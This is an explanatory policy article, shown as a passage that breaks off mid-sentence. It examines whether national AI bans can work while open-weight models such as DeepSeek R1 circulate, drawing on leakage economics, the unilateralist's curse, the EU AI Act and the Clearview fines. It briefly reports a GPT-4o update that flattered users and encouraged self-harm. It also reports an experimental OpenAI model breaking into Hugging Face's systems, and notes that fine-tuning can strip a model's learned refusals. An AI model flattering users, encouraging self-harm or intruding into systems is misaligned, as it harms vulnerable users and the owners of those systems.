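# Can a ban on dangerous AI work in some countries while others publish open-weight models?

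## What regional bans cover, and what publishing a model's weights changes

A regional AI ban legally prohibits building, publishing, supplying or using an AI system in only one country or bloc. Governments have imposed such bans on chatbots that mishandle personal data, tools for making sexual images of real people, and models they consider too useful to attackers. How much a ban can achieve depends partly on how the developer distributes the system. A government can order a company to switch off a service for the country's residents, but it cannot recall a model file that people have already copied to thousands of computers.

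On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek for information about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that European data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The authority disagreed, and found that the website still worked. On 30 January it issued *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an order that immediately limited DeepSeek's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. The order covered the service but not the files of R1, the model DeepSeek had published that month. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, pointed out in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that those files stayed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

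Three days after the order, a Hugging Face user named fdaudens counted 2 million downloads of the original R1 files and another 6 million of about 800 models that other people had derived from them. By the time the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model had been downloaded 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times, and these totals aren't broken down by country. Even so, by then nobody could have listed everyone who had a copy.

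### Weights, copies and hosts

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing.

A developer can keep that file private, let people use the model through an app, or let other companies' software send requests to the model through a programming interface (an API). All of these count as closed access, because users never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers that term too generous, because most developers withhold the training data and code that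 a user would need to rebuild the model from scratch. This difference matters little for a ban, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

Someone who has the weights can run the model locally, on a computer they own or rent. Large models need expensive machines, but after release other people compress the files, which lowers the hardware cost. Unsloth, a software company, offers compressed copies of R1 on its Hugging Face page *DeepSeek R1*, along with a free beginner's notebook for altering a smaller model. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains that the original developer receives no data from a local copy and cannot control its use.

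One of the Garante's complaints was that DeepSeek stored Italians' data in China. An Italian who runs R1 on her own machine sends nothing to China, so the free circulation of the weights did not undermine that part of the order. It would have defeated an order against something the model can do, such as writing malicious code. CEPS presents the Italian case as a sign of how little enforcement achieves against a downloadable file, but that reading does not fit the complaint about data storage.

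Some hosts, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, store model files for download. Others run the model on their own computers and sell access to people who lack the hardware. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can sell this access once the weights are public, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. A closed model usually has one supplier, or a few that its developer has approved, while an open-weight model can have dozens in as many countries, none of which needs the developer's consent beyond the terms of the licence. Those terms give weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

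Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to medical notes, or a university to adapt one to a minority language. Users can also use it to remove some of the safeguards against dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters, which run outside the model, from refusals, which are learned in training and stored in the weights. A user with a local copy can leave the filters off and undo the refusals by fine-tuning, and thousands of published text models exist for this purpose. Some developers also allow fine-tuning of closed models, but on their own computers, where they can inspect the data and stop the job.

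A model's abilities can also spread without anyone else obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer cheaply copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. API access to a closed model can be enough. Some American officials have alleged that Chinese companies distilled American models, and Tech Policy Press describes proposed restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for this. A country that bans its developers from publishing weights therefore cannot assume that their models' abilities will stay within its borders.

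### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that runs its own model can monitor use, cut off individual customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working even if OpenAI had stopped distributing the file.

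Removing a published model is still useful, even though publication is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that when Hugging Face or GitHub takes a model down, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier. Determined ones look for a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Future models can also still be controlled. Because publication is irreversible, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as unusually important. It recommends intermediate steps, such as access for researchers only, that let a developer watch what happens before publishing the weights.

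### Four acts that a ban can target

A law can forbid training a model, publishing its weights, supplying it to others, or using it, and who has to obey depends on which of these acts it forbids.

A ban on training applies to anyone who builds or alters a model. Under the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026, anyone who creates or adapts an AI system to produce child sexual abuse images, or who possesses or supplies such a system, faces up to five years in prison, according to Al-Ahed News' *IWF Warns* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. The word "adapts" matters because fine-tuning takes little computing power, so such an offence has to cover individuals with a downloaded model as well as companies with data centres.

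A ban on publishing weights binds the developer and has to come before the release. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring developers in China to get a licence to export core technology, including weights, for the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. It would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and speed up licences for other open-source technology, so it is unclear how many open releases the rule would prevent. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and reports that access to certain AI services through apps,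 websites and APIs would not be restricted. The two accounts also differ on whether the thresholds apply only to models trained on what Beijing classes as "important data".

The proposal is a draft, with a consultation period that ran to 15 November, but exporters' duty to register covered transfers took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A month later Alibaba presented its newest flagship model without publishing the weights. The draft may not be the reason, since Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* records that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed before April, apparently for business reasons.

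A ban on supplying a model applies to the company that runs it or distributes its weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). For an open-weight model, the same ban would have to reach every host rather than a single company, and a national law most easily binds hosts on its own territory. CEPS still considers hosts the best remaining point of control and wants the European Union to place duties on Hugging Face and GitHub.

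A ban on using AI for a particular purpose applies to the user. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), it has been a crime in the United Kingdom since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The law applies regardless of which model the offender used or where its developer is based, but published weights make the offence harder to detect because a model run on a private computer leaves no records with a provider.

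Political proposals often don't specify what they would ban. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks whether a US ban on Chinese open models would cover an American company that runs such a model on its own servers, an American start-up that has improved one, or a modified version on a European host. A ban on use would cover the company running the model on its own servers, but a ban on supply from China might not cover any of the three.

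### Harm from inside and harm from outside

The location of the person causing harm matters as much as the act the law forbids. Local-use harm is done inside the banning country by people and firms its law can reach. Cross-border harm is done to people in the banning country by someone outside it.

The EU AI Act prohibits employers in most workplaces from using emotion recognition, software meant to infer workers' feelings from their faces or voices. A regulator can enforce this ban because an employer has an address, assets that can be fined, and staff who can complain. If the employer stops using the software, the harm stops, even if the software rests on an open-weight model that remains free to download. A regulator has no such means of stopping an attacker abroad. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security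 company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Any of those countries could forbid its own residents to download the model, but hackers elsewhere would still have it.

The same technology can cause both local-use and cross-border harm. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate with a foreign app causes local-use harm, because the police can reach the teenager even when they cannot reach the app's owner. If a stranger in another country makes the same image, the harm is cross-border.

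A ban at home can even weaken the defence against attacks from abroad. According to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, because hosted models had refused to do so. A law against such models would have denied Hugging Face that tool. This is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often a ban would hinder defenders.

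### What "effective" can mean

People who disagree about whether a ban works are often measuring different things. The narrowest test is whether harmful uses within the country become rarer, and a ban on emotion recognition at work could pass it completely. A broader test is how much harm residents suffer, wherever it comes from. If most of that harm comes from abroad, a country can enforce its ban perfectly and still see little improvement.

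A third standard is delay, by which a ban can be worth having even if everyone expects it to fail eventually. If open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, restricting the closed models keeps the same ability from becoming available to anyone for that long. Defenders can use this time, which theorists call an adaptation buffer, to repair their systems. CEPS puts the present lag at six months and sees it as a possible advantage, provided the right defenders get early access. It is concerned that Anthropic first shared Mythos with companies the size of Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while smaller organisations waited.

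The most demanding standard for a ban is whether it reduces harm worldwide. A ban that sends a developer or its customers abroad may satisfy the country's own citizens but barely change the global total, a problem economists call leakage.

All four tests require an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the same problem for model releases, using the term "marginal risk" for the danger a new open-weight model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. If an equally capable model is already free to download, stopping one more release prevents little. The report also warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

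The evidence covers some of these tests better than others. Studies of government blocks on websites and apps measure use within the country. Laboratory comparisons of open and closed models estimate how long a delay might last. Records of cyberattacks are the most direct evidence of harm to residents from abroad. Chip controls and the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals are evidence on whether a group of countries can change what happens outside its borders.

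## Theoretical models of a ban that binds only some countries

Climate economists have worked for decades on a similar problem, called carbon leakage. If one country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production moves to countries where factories don't pay, and emissions there rise. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses*, measure leakage as the increase in emissions in the rest of the world divided by the reduction in the countries that adopted the policy. If those countries cut 100 tonnes and other countries add 20, leakage is 20% and the world emits 80 tonnes less.

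The same ratio can measure leakage from an AI ban, with activity in place of tonnes. Suppose a ban closes ten equally large companies that sell tools for making sexual deepfakes, and two of them reopen abroad and win back all their own customers. Leakage is then 20%, and the ban has removed 80% of the trade.

### How much activity leaks

Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Branger and Quirion found a typical range of 5% to 25% across 25 studies, with a mean of 14%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed modelling studies of carbon markets and found a mean of 27%, with individual estimates from -8% to 90%. These estimates are mostly forecasts. Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened found some investment leaving the European Union, but their findings on trade in goods conflict. After 30 years of research, there is little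 consensus even on whether leakage is positive or negative, according to *The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions, 1997–2017*.

Leakage is negative when a policy also reduces emissions abroad, for instance because foreign firms adopt cleaner technology that the policy encouraged. An AI ban could similarly reduce risk abroad if it pushed developers to invent better safeguards and foreign developers copied them.

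Leakage should fall as the group of participating countries grows. In the models that Chen and colleagues compared, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered estimated leakage by almost 5 percentage points. In one study they cite, estimated leakage through lost competitiveness was 28% if the European Union acted without China and 3% if China joined. They also describe leakage within a single country, when a policy covers only some firms in an industry. An AI law with a size threshold encourages this kind of leakage, because users and developers can switch to models just below the threshold.

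The carbon leakage percentages are a poor guide to open-weight models, because a published model file can be copied without being made again. To replace 100 tonnes of lost steel, foreign mills have to make another 100 tonnes, which takes furnaces, ore and buyers. Suppose a ban stops four companies from publishing similar models, and one foreign company publishes its own in response. Leakage is 25% measured by releases but 100% measured by what people can download, because one release serves everybody. The carbon percentages may be a better guide to hosted services, where every additional customer uses computing power that someone has to pay for.

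### When a single holdout is enough

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why some international problems are much harder than others. He looks at benefits that reach every country, whether or not it helped pay for them, and asks how countries' efforts combine. For climate change the efforts add up, so each tonne of emissions avoided helps wherever it is avoided. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of a climate agreement without noticeably damaging it. Eradicating a disease is a "weakest link" problem, because one country that fails to eliminate the disease undoes the work of all the others. Developing a new vaccine is a "best shot" problem, because one successful laboratory is enough for the world.

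AI bans fall at different points on this scale. A rule against emotion recognition at work hardly depends on other countries, because it protects the employees of the country that adopts it. Closing small deepfake services resembles cutting emissions, at least while each service has its own customers, because every closure removes some of the supply. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, because one publication anywhere supplies everyone. Defence sometimes works the opposite way, since one engineer who fixes a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the update.

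Weakest-link problems can sometimes be solved, as the eradication of smallpox shows. Barrett explains that once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop paying for vaccination. Some poor countries needed money and help, but they did not profit from keeping smallpox.

The last country that allows publication of a powerful model may well profit, because its developers face less competition and customers who want an open model can't get one elsewhere. This resembles what Barrett calls a chicken game, in which some countries do better by behaving differently from the rest. Persuading the last country to join the ban then takes payments, trade penalties or both, as in the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

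### The unilateralist's curse

A country that stays outside a ban may have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for the world, but each misjudges the value of publishing by some random amount. If publishing is harmful, it still happens when just one member overestimates its value enough to go ahead, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

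The mathematics is short. Let *n* be the number of developers able to publish and *p* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody publishes is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*.

In the original model, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and *p* is the chance that the error is large enough to make a harmful step look beneficial. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is -1, each member has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. With four members, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%.

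In an invented example of a regional ban, six developers can train a certain dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it in any year. Governments then bring the developers under the ban one at a time, and each one obeys it.

| Developers still free to publish | Chance that at least one publishes within a year | Reduction from binding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 7 points |
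| 5 | 67% | 8 points |
| 4 | 59% | 10 points |
| 3 | 49% | 13 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 0 | 0% | |

Binding three developers lowers the chance from 74% to 49%, and binding five lowers it to 20%. Each additional developer bound lowers the chance by more than the one before, because fewer others could publish instead. A country that is home to three of the six developers lowers the chance by 25 points if it acts alone, and by another 49 points if it persuades the countries that host the other three to follow.

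With one developer still free, the chance of publication rises to 67% within five years. That developer takes five years to publish on average, while the first of six free developers takes less than a year and a half. In this example, a ban that binds five of the six therefore delays publication by several years but doesn't prevent it permanently.

These figures are correct only if the developers decide independently. Real developers do not, because they read the same research, watch the same rivals and react to the same scandals. Suppose that in half of all years every developer has a 35% chance of publishing, and in the other half every developer has a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of six free developers publishes is 59% instead of 74%, because they tend to publish in the same years. Binding five still leaves a 20% chance, so the ban achieves less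 than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where all six always make the same choice, the chance is 20% whether or not five are bound.

A ban can also change *p* for the developers it doesn't bind. If the last free developer sees an opportunity in being the only open supplier, and its chance of publishing rises to 50%, binding five developers is about as effective as binding three was when *p* was 20%. But a developer that relies on distilling or adapting other companies' models may have nothing dangerous to publish once those companies withdraw them, so its chance may fall below 20%.

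Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy for well-meaning decision-makers that needs no government. Someone considering publishing should ask why equally capable people have held back, and treat their restraint as evidence. In one version of their model, four members who follow this advice should each act only if the apparent benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. The advice is unlikely to restrain a company that publishes to win customers, but the formula still applies to such a company because it does not matter why *p* is above zero.

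The argument also depends on the assumption that publication is harmful. If publication is beneficial, having many independent developers is an advantage, because one overcautious company can't stop the others from publishing. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history has many examples of welcome unilateral action, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Someone who thinks open models mostly help defenders will read the table as a measure of the benefits lost under a ban.

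National laws only shift the problem from developers to governments. If every developer defers to its own government, the model is published in whichever country judges publication most favourably, and that country's government may be wrong. A treaty that needs every country's consent has the opposite weakness, because any one country can block it.

### What a delay is worth

The table counts publications, but residents of the banning country care about harm, which can come from other residents or from people abroad, as the previous section explained. Suppose a new AI ability leads to 100 harmful incidents a year in a country, 40 caused by residents and 60 by people abroad. If the country bans the ability and the ban halves the number of incidents that residents cause, 80 incidents a year remain, 20 caused by residents and 60 by people abroad.

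The result depends heavily on the share of incidents that residents caused before the ban. The same ban would have left 55 incidents if residents had caused 90 of the 100, and 97 or 98 if they had caused 5. Sexual images made by classmates are probably closer to the first case, and attacks by foreign hackers closer to the second. In the original example, leakage would raise the total from 80 to 85 incidents a year if a quarter of the 20 prevented incidents happened anyway because some residents hired a service abroad.

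Now suppose that the ban also delays the ability everywhere by four months, because the developer that would have published first is in the banning country. Nobody can misuse the ability during those months. Over the remaining eight months, incidents occur at a rate of 80 a year, so there are about 53 in the first year and 80 in each later year.

Most of the first-year gain comes from the delay. Four months without the ability prevents about 33 incidents, and the restriction on residents prevents another 13 in the rest of the year. Over five years the restriction prevents more, because it continues to prevent 20 incidents a year while the delay happens only once. A ban on use alone causes no delay abroad. A government can cause one only if it binds a developer whose release the rest of the world is waiting for and no unbound rival is ready to publish the same thing. The four-month figure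 is invented, but laboratory comparisons of open and closed models give some idea of realistic delays.

The four months prevent more incidents if defenders use them as an adaptation buffer. Suppose software companies with early access repair enough weaknesses to prevent a quarter of all later incidents. The first-year total falls from 53 to 40, and each later year has 60 incidents instead of 80. Over five years the repairs prevent about 93 incidents, nearly three times the 33 or so that the delay alone prevents. They also protect against attackers abroad, whom the ban cannot reach.

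Barrett expects countries to respond to bioterrorism in a similar way. Preventing an attack benefits the whole world, but the country that pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit and can't be sure that others will do their share. He therefore expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A buffer is most useful when there is a similar way to limit the damage. Companies can patch software in weeks, though many of their customers install the patch late or never. It is less clear how a school could use four months' notice of a better tool for faking nude photographs.

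### Moving abroad or obeying everywhere

Both examples treat developers as either bound or free, but a company can sometimes choose between the two. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe this choice as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates activity on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving the same customers (regulatory arbitrage). Finally, the government either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its law to conduct abroad.

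Arbitrage is easiest for digital products, because customs officers cannot seize them at a port. Google scanned books for its Google Books service in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and Europeans could still use the result. An AI developer could likewise train a model in one country for users in another. Companies that move can also weaken the rules in the country that receives them. Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments which gain jobs and exports from these companies have a reason to keep their laws lenient, while other countries bear the harm.

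Strict rules can also spread to countries that haven't adopted them. After the European Union required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on its iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere. This is called the Brussels effect, a term associated with the legal scholar Anu Bradford. It requires a large market with a capable regulator, a product that is expensive to make in several versions, and other governments that don't care enough to keep the foreign standard out.

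Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI will meet the last condition. Governments regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the authors expect fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation. They also note that Apple and Meta withheld some of their AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model differs from both arbitrage and the Brussels effect, and it places no new limits on companies elsewhere.

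Free publication weakens the threat behind the Brussels effect, which is that a regulator can shut a company out of its market. That threat normally works because the company earns money there. A developer that gives away its weights and sells nothing in Europe has no European revenue to lose. Europeans can still get the weights from a host or from one another, so closing the market may not keep the model out.

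However, many developers that publish weights do want revenue. They may sell a hosted version of the same model, charge companies for support, or use the free model to attract customers to a larger paid one. The EU AI Act can apply to a provider wherever it is based if its system affects the European market. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes suppliers of defective products pay for the harm they cause. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity but covers open-weight models that are part of a commercial offering.

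For a developer like this, a European rule can reach further if the model is published than if it is closed. A company that runs a chatbot can restrict it only for Europeans, but a published file is the same for everyone, and its developer cannot keep Europeans from obtaining it. If European law forbids releasing some ability and the developer obeys, nobody in the world gets that release. The developer will weigh its European income against its gains from publishing worldwide, so it is most likely to obey if it earns a lot in Europe. The rule has little influence over a university laboratory, an anonymous group, or a company with a protected market at home.

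### The displacement argument

All these models assume that a ban at worst fails to reduce harm. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction can make the world less safe even when many people obey it. If people lose access to an AI system and get no supervised alternative, some of them switch to smuggled chips, foreign providers or copies on their own computers, and then nobody keeps records, notices patterns or cuts off abusers.

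Gomes presents evidence of such movement on both the supply side and the demand side. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed models on ordinary computers. Poorer countries also object to restricting open weights because it would make them more dependent on foreign suppliers, which matters to them even if safety does not suffer. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and in many of the others a downloaded model is the main alternative to renting a foreign one.

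The second example shows when displacement would cancel out a ban. Before the ban, residents cause 40 incidents a year. The ban stops half the offenders, and the other half move to software that nobody monitors. If each of them then causes twice as many incidents before anyone intervenes, the total is 40 again. If each causes three times as many, it rises to 60. In general, a ban increases harm when the share of offenders who continue, multiplied by the factor by which lost oversight increases the damage each one does, is greater than one.

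Whether this happens depends on which users leave monitored services. The argument requires that some people who cause serious harm used a monitored service before the ban and were restrained by the monitoring. Most employees who ignore a company's AI policy probably want to finish their work faster. They may leak confidential documents, but few intend anything as harmful as an attack on a power grid. Skilled criminals who fear detection have good reason to avoid monitored services from the start, so a ban removes no oversight in their case. Gomes accepts that people who specifically want to evade oversight will not use supervised alternatives, even if governments offer them. The argument therefore depends mostly on offenders who are careless enough to use a monitored service before a ban but determined enough to replace it afterward. Neither the smuggling case nor the Gartner survey shows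 how many of them there are. The survey also lacks a figure for employees who stopped when their employer told them to.

The effect of a ban also depends on what it covers. If a government forbids open-weight models but leaves closed services legal, the easiest replacement for most people is a service that keeps records and can suspend accounts, so use moves towards oversight. The displacement argument is stronger against restrictions on closed services. When Anthropic disabled two of its closed models for everyone in June 2026, any customer who switched to a downloaded model moved to one that no provider could monitor. Gomes's claim allows for this difference. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and says that displacement may offset the gain when no supervised alternative replaces what the government restricted.

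## Legal analysis: whom a national ban can reach abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model on Hugging Face. A volunteer copies it to another website, a cloud company in Frankfurt sells access to it, a recruitment firm in Lyon builds it into a product that screens job applicants, and a student in Milan runs a compressed copy on her own computer. European legislators can write rules for all five, but enforcing those rules is harder because a government can normally search offices, seize assets and arrest people only on its own territory.

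### The foreign developer

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output. The Act covers free supply that is part of a commercial activity, so the Hangzhou company can't avoid the Act by charging nothing. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission listed uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market.

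The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model is the trained file, which can do many kinds of task, while a system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or an applicant screener. Article 5 prohibits certain practices involving systems, including manipulating people in harmful ways, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet for recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school. An amendment adds tools for sexual deepfakes to the list, which a later section covers. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But publishing a model that somebody else could turn into an emotion-recognition tool does not by itself breach Article 5.

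The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under Article 5, or are subject to the transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic media. The developer of an open-source model need not write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude developers that charge for the model or forbid commercial use. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which meets these conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models does not, partly because it requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission.

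Open-source developers also lose the relief if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and, if based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative.

An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that keeps the developer's documents and answers regulators' questions. The representative has no control over copies of the weights. If it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission, which leaves the Commission without a local contact when it needs to deal with the suspected breach.

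CEPS counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions and argues that they showed how little a representative can do once weights circulate. The investigations were a poor test of this, because the requirement to appoint a representative only took effect in August 2025, seven months after R1's release. R1 would probably have been exempt anyway. DeepSeek built it on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. CEPS is still right that no representative could have recalled the weights.

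Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. If the Hangzhou company agreed to withdraw its model, it could delete the original page and stop issuing updates, but the copies in Frankfurt, Lyon and Milan would still work.

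By December 2026 there was no publicly known fine, restriction or withdrawal under the AI Act against the provider of an open-weight model. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, so this is little evidence of whether it will use them. CEPS doubts that the Commission has the expertise. It wants the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to test offensive hacking abilities itself, and notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The AI Office wouldn't face that obstacle with an open-weight model, which it can download and test without anyone's permission.

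### Fines on Clearview AI

A European authority can fine a foreign company long before it can collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them and sells police forces a tool that searches them by face. Five European authorities fined it for breaking data protection law.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
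| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public record that Clearview has paid any of it. The company responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Criminal charges could restrict the managers' travel to Europe even if the company never pays.

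The British case depended on whether the law applied at all. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of data protection law. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. It held that the law can cover a foreign company whose service helps its customers monitor people in the United Kingdom, even if those customers are foreign government agencies. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ruling strengthens the British regulator's claim to jurisdiction, but the regulator still has no new way to collect fines from a company without British assets.

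Courts in Clearview's own country had more power over it. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States. European regulators also succeeded against users in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview's tool unlawfully. The fine dealt with use in Sweden, but Swedes' photographs could remain in the database for police elsewhere to search.

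A court order would be easier to enforce against Clearview than against many publishers of open weights. Clearview is one company with a known address, and it runs its own service, so it could delete the photographs if a court forced it to. An anonymous developer may have no known address, and even a developer who obeys a court order can't delete other people's copies.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

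The Garante based its January 2025 order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. DeepSeek denied that the regulation applied to it. It had removed its app from the Italian app stores before the order, so the removal isn't evidence that the order worked. The order didn't cover the weights on Hugging Face, which stayed available.

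DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The case suggests that a foreign developer with no European office may obey a modest demand if it wants to keep its European users. But a clearer warning takes a developer little effort, so the case doesn't suggest that DeepSeek would agree to withdraw a model.

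### Repositories, mirrors and cloud hosts

The platforms that host model files are easier to regulate. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which has large European revenues to protect. CEPS calls such platforms the one means of control Europe hasn't used.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability, and national authorities can order it to remove the content. Illegal content includes anything that breaches EU law or the law of a member state. If legislators outlawed a particular model file, authorities could use this procedure to have it removed from Hugging Face, but at present they mostly lack a law that makes the file itself illegal.

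In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner used the Digital Services Act to report DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek was transferring users' data to China. She could not have reported the model's weights on that ground, since running a copy locally does not send users' data to China.

A removal order is less effective against the mirror, the second website to which the volunteer copied the file. A host can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. If the volunteer lives in the EU, the police may be able to find him. If the mirror is a Chinese repository or a peer-to-peer network with no central server, European authorities can do little except order internet providers to block addresses. A later section examines how well such blocks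 work.

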